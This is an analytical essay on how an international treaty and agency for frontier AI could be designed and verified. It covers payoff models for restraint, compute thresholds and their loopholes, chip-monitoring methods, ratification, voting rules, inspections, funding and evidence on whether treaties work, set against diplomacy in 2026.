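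States may keep most of their treaties because most treaties ask very little of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this classic argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), replying to scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that punishment matters less than help and persuasion. Downs and his co-authors measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier punishment to hold.

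Suppose a treaty requires developers to test whether new models can help with biological weapons, and the leading companies already do this. Every party would comply from the first day, but that would not show whether the same governments would respect a limit that cost their companies billions of dollars.

Climate change is the usual counterexample to the ozone case. The 1992 climate convention also set no binding targets, and states added some in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. But the United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada left it. States could strengthen the ozone agreement because chemical companies had developed substitutes to sell, scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the parties restricted trade with states that stayed out. The easy first treaty gave governments a forum for negotiation, but it probably would not have been enough on its own.

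Still, the 1996 argument is about what compliance proves, and it does not show that easy agreements never lead to harder ones. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three scholars, suggests starting instead with a small group of committed states that adopts strict rules and admits others later, so that reluctant states cannot weaken the rules at the beginning. This would be difficult for AI, because the states most willing to accept strict rules are not the ones with the frontier developers.

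An easy agreement on AI would be worth having if it produced things a stricter one would need but could not get quickly, such as trained inspectors and a register of chips. It should also require the leading states to do something they would rather not do. If each had to admit inspectors to even one large data centre, their compliance would be much better evidence of commitment than reports they were happy to write.

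### When restraint is better than racing

Suppose that Arden and Brenia are the only two states able to build frontier AI. Each can restrain its developers or let them race. The table gives the value of each outcome, with Arden's first:

| | Brenia restrains | Brenia races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Arden races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Arden and Brenia would both rather show restraint together than race together. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Without an agreement they can check, they both race and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

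Now suppose they agree to restrain, and Arden considers a secret training run. If nobody notices, it gets 8 instead of 6, a gain of 2. If inspectors catch it, Brenia starts racing too and Arden ends up with 2, which is 6 less than it hoped for. Arden does better by keeping its promise if:

chance of detection × loss from the response > gain from cheating

With these numbers, the chance of detection must be more than 2/6, or one in three. The inspectors don't have to be perfect, but the required chance depends heavily on how quickly the other state can respond and how much a secret success would be worth:

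| Case | Gain from cheating | Loss from the response | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenia responds in time, and Arden ends with 2 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Brenia responds late, and Arden ends with 5 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Brenia responds very late, and Arden ends with 7 | 2 | 1 | Impossible |
| A secret success is worth 20, but Brenia responds in time | 14 | 18 | 78% |

In the third case, even certain detection would not deter Arden, because it would still be better off breaking its promise than keeping it. Other states had the same problem with North Korea's nuclear programme.

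Speed affects detection as well as the response. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a secret run, they have a 34 percent chance of catching one that lasts four months, which is just enough in the first case. Their chance of catching a three-month run is only 27 percent. Developers with more chips could finish sooner and be less likely to get caught.

False alarms make matters worse because they punish honest states. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest Arden one time in ten, and Brenia responds by racing. Arden's average payoff from honesty then falls from 6 to 5.6, and the chance of catching a real cheat has to rise from 33 percent to 40 percent to keep Arden honest.

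No government has real numbers for this formula, and the model leaves out other countries and disagreements within each government. It also assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose Arden values winning the race at 10 and losing it at 0, and thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. The race is then worth 7 to Arden, more than the 6 it gets from restraint, so it has no reason to sign, however good the inspectors are.

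Both leading governments may expect to win the AI race. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If each side gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but an agreement would still have to satisfy both.

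Fear of AI itself could make restraint more attractive than racing. If Arden also thought the race had a one in five chance of ending in disaster for everyone, the value of racing would fall from 7 to 5.6, slightly less than the value of restraint. Better evidence about the risks, for instance from a scientific panel, could therefore do more to bring about an agreement than better inspections.

### Defining what is forbidden

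Inspectors can only look for something that the treaty defines. Training compute is the most popular choice for AI because, unlike danger, it can be counted. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European, American and British systems have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, without setting up an independent technical way to check them.

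A threshold also invites developers to stay just below it. Ansari describes four loopholes that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- A developer can take an existing model and improve it with further training, which typically needs less than 1 percent of the original computation.
- It can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. This is called distillation.
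- It can train a small model and enlarge it afterwards.
- It can spend more computation when the model is answering questions, instead of during training.

A developer could also try to hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that a developer could in theory hide such a run as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each.

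Treaty drafters could close some of these loopholes by counting all the computation that went into a model, including the models it learned from, and by adding up everything one developer does. The fourth loophole would be much harder to close, because the same computation also serves ordinary customers. An agreement might therefore need tests of what a model can do as well as a limit on the computation that goes into it. Such tests would be less precise than a computation limit, and states would have more room to argue about the results.

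### What inspectors could detect

Ansari reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI hardware. Some methods appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready and a secure one is not. These are the main examples:

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power readings, inspections on site, export controls |
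| Needs engineering but no basic research | A register of chips, software that checks where a chip is, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a training run only after several governments approve it cryptographically |

Using methods that are ready, an agency could learn a good deal about where large data centres are and whether they are busy. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was 95 percent accurate across ten kinds of model. But those tests were done under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an operator who tries to disguise the work.

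Locating chips is a promising next step. A server sends a chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip in one country cannot reply fast enough to appear right next to a server in another. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

A treaty would most need methods that show what chips have computed without revealing the developer's secrets, but these methods are the least ready. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. The chip also has a secure area that can prove which program it ran. According to Ansari, the available versions could not yet do this for many chips working together, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Secure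 meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total.

A state could also attack its own chips in a laboratory, and Ansari accepts that no design would stop a determined government. The goal should be chips that show signs of tampering, much as a broken seal alerts a nuclear inspector. A state could open a few chips, but opening thousands would be slow and leave evidence.

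This standard fits the payoff condition, which requires a good chance of detection rather than certainty. Combining several weak methods also raises the chance of detection. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance of catching a secret run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. However, a site that inspectors don't know about could escape all three.

Ansari's ratings are based on one researcher's reading of other people's work and involved no new hardware tests. They are probably a fair guide to what is ready, but they don't measure how likely a government is to catch cheating. No published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting AI training by its power use. Pilot inspections could supply some of these numbers, and two rival states could run them without first agreeing on a limit.

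The best time to start may also not last, because chip registers and export controls depend on there being few chip makers. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, an agreement would have to cover many more factories, and the United States would have less to offer in return for inspections.

### Approval at home

Even if the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a text, the United States might not be able to join. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention with seven votes to spare. Senators can also leave a treaty waiting indefinitely. President Clinton sent them the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

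American presidents make international agreements by other means much more often than by treaty. Congress can approve an agreement by a simple majority in both houses, which is how the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948 and the World Trade Organization in the 1990s. In 1972 Congress approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles the same way. This route would suit an AI agency well, because Congress would have to pass a law anyway to let foreign inspectors into private data centres and to pay the agency's dues.

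A president can also make some agreements alone. This is the fastest way, but a 1961 law forbids the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether frontier AI models count as armaments, and opponents of an agreement would argue that they do. The next president can undo the decision, too. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

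Senate approval of a treaty offers limited protection against a later president withdrawing from it. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it thirty years earlier. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to question how long any American commitment would last.

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. The committee has about 170 members and normally meets every two months. It follows the Communist Party's leadership, so it can approve agreements quickly, as it did with the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing ceremony. It also delays approval when the leadership prefers to wait, as it has done with the nuclear test ban.

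The American system is a bigger obstacle to an agreement, but it can help American negotiators. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) explains that a negotiator who faces a difficult legislature can demand more, because the other side knows the legislature would reject a weaker deal. But China could make the concessions and the Senate could still reject the deal. A separate vote in Congress on the inspection law before the negotiations end would reassure both sides.

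### How long treaties take

Approval at home is only part of the time that a treaty takes. The dates for the start of negotiations are approximate, since diplomats often talk informally for years beforehand:

| Treaty | Start | Text agreed | In force | Years from start to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy agency's statute | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3.6 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4.6 |
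| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 25 |
| Nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 33 so far |
| High Seas Treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7.3 |
| Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | Needs 60 ratifications | 3.4 to an agreed text |

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, took effect on 17 January 2026 after 60 ratifications and now has 104 parties, according to allAfrica. The parties will not set up the secretariat or choose its location until their first conference, in January 2027. States that have not ratified by 12 December 2026 will have no vote at that conference. This gives slow governments a reason to hurry, as the first Executive Council did for the US Senate in 1997.

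The Pandemic Agreement shows that governments can adopt a text while important terms remain unsettled. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, before governments had settled how countries would share dangerous germs and the vaccines developed from them. They left that question to an annex, and no state can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex.

A treaty that demands a lot can still be negotiated quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty demanded a great deal of most countries, but it took under five years because both superpowers wanted it. If the United States and China wanted an AI treaty as much, they might finish one just as quickly. Secure chip meters would take at least that long to develop and deploy, so engineers would have to start work before the negotiations ended.

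### Where consent stood in late 2026

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a call for an international institution on frontier AI. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are also on the list, had signed the agreement to create WAICO two months earlier, so some governments see the two projects as compatible.

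The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability. Such an institution would be closer to an inspectorate than anything the General Assembly has created. But exploring the idea would not commit any state to joining. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not join the request.

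A meeting in Paris on 9 November produced a wider but weaker text, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026) counted six states and ten companies, perhaps because some signed late. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

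The signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, publish results that are not sensitive and warn one another about serious incidents. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. As Stanciuc notes, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It also does not mention a new institution, and on reporting incidents the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Five of the nine states had signed the September call, so they accepted much less in Paris than they had asked for seven weeks before.

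The United States opposes a global regulator. On 23 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, told the UN Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (MeriTalk). He added that even international dialogue must not drift towards global governance (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). An American official had taken the same position in June at a summit of the Pax Silica alliance (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

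China is more open. It does not object to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that big technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight, but he spent much of his speech attacking American dominance. China risks little by supporting oversight while the United States is certain to refuse it, so nobody knows whether China would admit inspectors.

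The United States and China held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a regular dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In late September, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one an "AI" dialogue. In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

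Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to set up the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. All of this would also help a later agency, which would need the same reporting laws and definitions.

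Both governments had said the next round of talks would take place by the end of November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in general (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

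The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it falls outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, and that they have yet to decide what counts as a major operation. The understanding would also count as shallow by the 1996 measure, since neither army is known to have planned to let a machine start a war.

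Trump's own position is unclear. After the meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. On the same trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. These statements are compatible if he wants each country to regulate its own companies. That position would allow the incident channel and perhaps shared testing methods, but not an agency that could inspect American data centres.

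## Choices in structure, compared across the cases

The United States objects to an agency with power over American developers. An agency's power depends on its rules, which differ widely across the existing bodies and MIRI's draft.

| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Who may order or stop an inspection | How rules change | What follows a breach | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
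| International Atomic Energy Agency | Any state the Conference approves | 35-seat Board, usually by simple majority | Staff, within each state's own safeguards agreement | Two-thirds of members ratify; wider access needs each state's agreement | Report to the Security Council | Written notice; three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Chemical weapons organisation | Any state | Conference and 41-seat Council, by two-thirds | Any party can demand one; three-quarters of the Council can stop it | Technical changes bind all if nobody objects, or by Conference vote | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | 90 days' notice |
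| Test ban organisation, if its treaty were in force | Any state | Conference and 51-seat Council | 30 of 51 votes to start one | Much as for chemical weapons | Loss of rights; referral to the UN | Six months' notice |
| Civil aviation organisation | UN members and some others | 36-seat Council, by two-thirds for standards | Staff audit governments by agreement | Standards apply by default; a state can opt out | Public warning; others may restrict flights | One year's notice |
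| Maritime organisation | Any state | Committees, by two-thirds for pollution rules | Ports inspect ships; the organisation audits governments | Tacit acceptance | Ports can detain ships | One year's notice |
| Financial Action Task Force | By invitation | All members, by consensus | Officials from other countries evaluate each member | Members revise the Recommendations | Public listing, after which banks may pull back | No treaty, so no notice period |
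| UN Security Council | Binds all UN members | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | The Council can order one | New resolution | Sanctions or force | No exit clause in the UN Charter |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | General Assembly | Nobody | New resolution | Nothing | No separate exit |
| WAICO | Any state the Council approves | Council, one vote each, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Nobody | Council coordinates rules; its power to bind is doubtful | Consultation | One year's notice |
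| MIRI's draft | Any state that accepts it | United States and China, each with a veto | Any party can ask; both powers must agree | The two powers agree, and everyone is bound | Sanctions, sabotage or air strikes | 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters |

The Security Council and MIRI's draft allow the harshest penalties, and both let the strongest states veto any action against themselves. Powerful states seem willing to accept a body that can use force on others, but only if they can stop it from using force on them.

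### Who can outvote whom

International bodies at first decided by unanimity. Technical unions began using majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*. At the end of the Second World War, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank gave some members more votes than others, while most UN bodies gave each state one vote.

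Suppose an AI agency has 38 members, as many as have signed the WAICO agreement, but unlike WAICO can set binding limits on training. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority, or 26 votes. One member, Arden, hosts 60 percent of the world's computation for frontier AI development. Another, Brenia, hosts 25 percent, and the other 36 share the rest. A proposal to lower the training threshold tenfold passes by 27 votes to 11, with Brenia in favour and Arden against.

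| Voting rule | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 26 of 38 members | Passes, and binds Arden |
| Board of 15, with five seats reserved for leading AI states | 10 of 15 seats | Passes by 11 to 4, if the board splits like the members |
| Double majority | 26 members that also host two-thirds of frontier development | Fails, because the supporters host at most 40 percent |
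| Two-power veto | Arden and Brenia both agree | Fails |

Under one state, one vote, Arden has less than 3 percent of the votes on a limit that mostly affects its own companies. It would need twelve allies to block the proposal. If the rule counted only votes cast, as WAICO's does, Arden would need fewer allies when many members were absent.

Reserved seats guarantee that Arden hears the evidence and can argue its case, but they don't protect it from being outvoted. Blocking a decision on the 15-member board takes six votes, so the five leading states would need one more vote even if they all voted together.

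A double majority protects Arden as long as it hosts more than a third of frontier development. Arden can then block the other states' decisions but cannot impose its own. The maritime organisation's objection rule, which counts both states and tonnage, is similar. The Monetary Fund goes further, giving the United States a veto that no clause explicitly grants, because the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes and the United States has about 16 percent. The difficulty for AI would be measuring each state's share, because a state could gain votes by building data centres.

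Arden and Brenia would accept a two-power veto more easily than any other rule, but it is the worst rule for everyone else. It also prevents the agency from acting against either of them, even though their conduct matters most.

States like Arden have accepted being outvoted on some subjects. The United States and Russia joined the chemical weapons organisation, where neither has a veto, and Russia has stayed despite losing important votes and its Council seat. But both had already largely decided to give up the weapons, whereas Arden would be letting other states decide how far its most valuable companies could go in training AI. It would probably accept majority votes on reporting forms or the choice of a director, but refuse them on the training limit itself. Drafters could therefore require a two-thirds vote for routine business and a double majority for limits, and let the staff publish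 inspectors' findings without a vote. Arden might object to publication as well, since a published finding could bring sanctions from other states.

### Starting an inspection or stopping one

An agency's rules can require a vote to start an inspection or a vote to stop one, and this choice can decide whether the inspection happens. Suppose Brenia accuses Arden of a secret training run, and the agency has a council of 41 other states. Twelve support Brenia, twelve support Arden, and 17 abstain to avoid offending either. Neither side has a majority of the council, so the inspection fails if a majority must vote to start it and goes ahead if a majority must vote to stop it.

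Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, and only twelve do. The test ban rule requires about 59 percent of the whole council, here 25 members, to vote for the inspection. Only twelve do, so it doesn't happen. The same abstentions therefore help the accuser under the first rule and the accused under the second.

A vote to start an inspection also takes time. The test ban council would have up to 96 hours to decide. A developer with 320,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days, so it could complete nearly half the run if the council took the full 96 hours.

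If inspections go ahead by default, a rival can more easily use them to harass Arden or try to obtain its developers' secrets. MIRI's draft limits how many short-notice inspections each country can receive in a year. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the Council can consider making a state that abused the procedure pay for the inspection. An AI agency could use both safeguards.

Arden might offer a compromise under which inspectors could enter declared data centres freely but would need a favourable vote to enter anywhere else, especially military sites. This would protect the places where a government would hide a forbidden run. Managed access, as in chemical inspections, is a better concession because inspectors still enter the site.

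Neither voting rule helps if no state is willing to make an accusation, as the unused challenge inspections show. Most visits should therefore require no accusation or vote.

### Which limits can change quickly

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer separates quick changes from slow ones more usefully than most treaties. To speed up cuts to a chemical they already control, its parties can adopt an "adjustment" by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed to add a group of refrigerants called HFCs, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large state would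 react to being outvoted on one.

Drafters of an AI treaty could divide its contents similarly:

| Annex, with quick changes | Main treaty, with fresh ratification |
|---|---|
| Training threshold, within a fixed range | A threshold outside that range |
| List of chips and how much each counts | Limits on a new activity, such as research |
| Reporting forms and deadlines | Inspection of a new kind of site, such as military bases |
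| Approved cameras, seals and software | Fees, fines or other penalties |

The left-hand column lists details of promises that states have already made, while the right-hand column lists new promises. The dispute over payments for ships' carbon emissions arose when a committee tried to put an item from the right-hand column into a technical annex.

A fixed range for the threshold would tell legislators the most they could be agreeing to. Suppose the treaty starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and lets the annex go as low as 10²⁴. If developers need three times less computation each year to reach the same ability, as in the estimate that MIRI's drafters cite, the threshold has to fall threefold a year to give the same protection. It would reach the bottom of the range after:

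ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Once the range ran out, states would have to ratify again. The High Seas Treaty took about two years to collect its 60 ratifications, so negotiators would have to reopen the AI treaty well before then. The treaty could also lower the threshold automatically each year unless members voted to stop it. This would favour safety when members could not agree, but Arden would insist on being able to vote for a higher threshold if larger models proved harmless.

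Even if a treaty's parties can change its rules quickly, domestic courts may not enforce the changes. In 2006 an American appeals court held that some later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were political commitments that US courts could not enforce. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring a regulator to apply changes to an AI agreement's annex, although the regulator's own procedure might take months.

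### Money, inspectors and secrets

Inspection is fairly cheap for governments. These rounded figures for recent years leave out voluntary contributions:

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for verification | About 2,500 |
| Chemical weapons organisation | About €80 million | About 500 |
| Test ban preparatory commission | About $130 million | About 300 |

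One large AI data centre can cost more than all three bodies spend in ten years. Staffing could still become a problem if the agency had to watch sites continuously. It takes about five people to staff one post day and night, allowing for holidays and training. Two posts at each of 100 data centres would need about 1,000 inspectors, twice the staff of the chemical weapons organisation. Cameras would reduce this number, as would tamper-resistant meters once they work.

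An AI agency would find it harder to recruit the right people than to fund their salaries at normal international rates, because leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. It could borrow experts from companies or national institutes, but this arrangement caused a lot of suspicion when the UN used it for inspections in Iraq. It could also pay more for a few technical posts. The chemical weapons organisation limits most staff to about seven years, so that new people with recent experience keep arriving. An AI agency might want shorter terms because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but inspectors would then be free sooner to work for a competitor of a company they had inspected, so their contracts would need to require a waiting period before they took such a job.

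The agency would be a target for spies. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the chemical weapons organisation's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Russia denied that they were spying. An AI agency that collected model files or training methods would give spies a much better reason to break in. Nuclear safeguards suggest a partial answer, because a state can keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises as long as inspectors can return to examine them. AI inspectors could similarly do their analysis on computers that never leave the data centre and send only their conclusions to headquarters. This would protect secrets but make it harder for another government to check those conclusions.

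Large donors and the host state could also put pressure on the agency. Under the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22 percent of the budget and China about 20 percent. If an AI agency used the same scale, either country could cut its income by about a fifth by refusing to pay. The World Health Organization cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after the United States announced its withdrawal. An AI agency could keep a year's spending in reserve, or collect a fee on chips instead of charging states. A fee of $30 a year on each of ten million registered chips would raise $300 million. Most of that would still come from companies in the same few countries, and the founding agreement would have to clearly authorise the fee.

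An organisation's host state controls who can enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the UN General Assembly moved part of its session to Geneva so that he could speak. Arden and Brenia would probably worry less about a headquarters in Vienna or The Hague than about one in either country. WAICO has chosen Shanghai for its headquarters, but the location matters less while WAICO has no inspectors.

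### Whether enforcement makes treaties work

An agency with fair voting and good inspectors could still have no effect. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest statistical evidence on whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects in numbers. They then combined the results of 82 higher-quality studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties. They judged only two of those 82 studies to be at serious risk of bias.

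The studies measured everything from child labour to trade, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale:

Z = estimated effect ÷ uncertainty of the estimate

The scale measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. A treaty that cut pollution by 2 percent, with an uncertainty of half a percentage point, would score 4, while one that cut it by 20 percent, with an uncertainty of ten points, would score only 2.

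*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect overall. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

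Outside trade and finance, the only design choice linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to start with an AI agency that only collects reports, but the evidence doesn't show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. States may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, as Downs and his co-authors would expect. "Oversight" is also a broad category, covering both committees that read governments' reports and inspectors in factories. The synthesis left out treaties between only two countries, including the Soviet-American missile agreements that inspired MIRI's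 draft. A failure to find an effect is also weak evidence that there was none, especially for security treaties, because nobody can observe the weapons that states would otherwise have built.

Members of a trade agreement can punish a breach by withdrawing something the offender wants, such as lower tariffs. Members of an AI agreement could similarly withdraw access to chips, which would work best against a state that cannot make its own.

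The effects were strongest when states signed. Writing for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman reports much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. He and Poirier think that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments. The nuclear test ban fits this, since most signatories have stopped testing even though the treaty is not in force. But governments often change their policy before they sign, and in a statistical study that earlier decision can easily look like an effect of the treaty.

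### How many organisations survive

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006, 216 had ceased to exist, or about 39 percent. It also found that states often create a new organisation instead of reforming an old one.

Large organisations with varied members tended to last longer, but Poirier and Hoffman found tentative signs that treaties had less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country weakens the text a little. Founders of an AI agency might therefore have to choose between an effective agreement and a lasting one. They could partly avoid this choice by starting with a small group, as Downs and his co-authors proposed. The survival figures may also exaggerate the benefit of size, because an organisation that lasts for decades has more time to gain members.

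The total includes many small bodies of little importance. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that major organisations die at considerably lower rates, though it identified 21 that had died since 1815. An agency that the leading AI states had joined would probably resemble these major organisations, but a WAICO with three members would not.

An international organisation can also fail by continuing to exist while doing little of its intended work. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) calls such organisations zombies. It examined international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52 percent as alive and functioning, nearly 38 percent as zombies and 10 percent as essentially dead. Organisations whose staff could act independently, and which attracted talented people, were more likely to remain active. Economic bodies differ from inspectorates, and talented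 people may prefer to join organisations that are already doing well. Even so, the results are a reason to treat recruitment as part of an agency's design and not leave it to the first director.

An international organisation can survive losing a member. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* used data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that one departure may not affect how long an organisation lasts, while several increase the risk that it will cease to exist. The departure of a region's dominant power can lead the remaining members to reform. An AI agency might also survive Arden's departure, but its inspectors would lose access to 60 percent of frontier development.

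In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with those of its own past. For an AI agency, the most useful measure would be the number of inspections it carried out each year in the countries with frontier developers, because delegates can keep meeting long after inspections have stopped.
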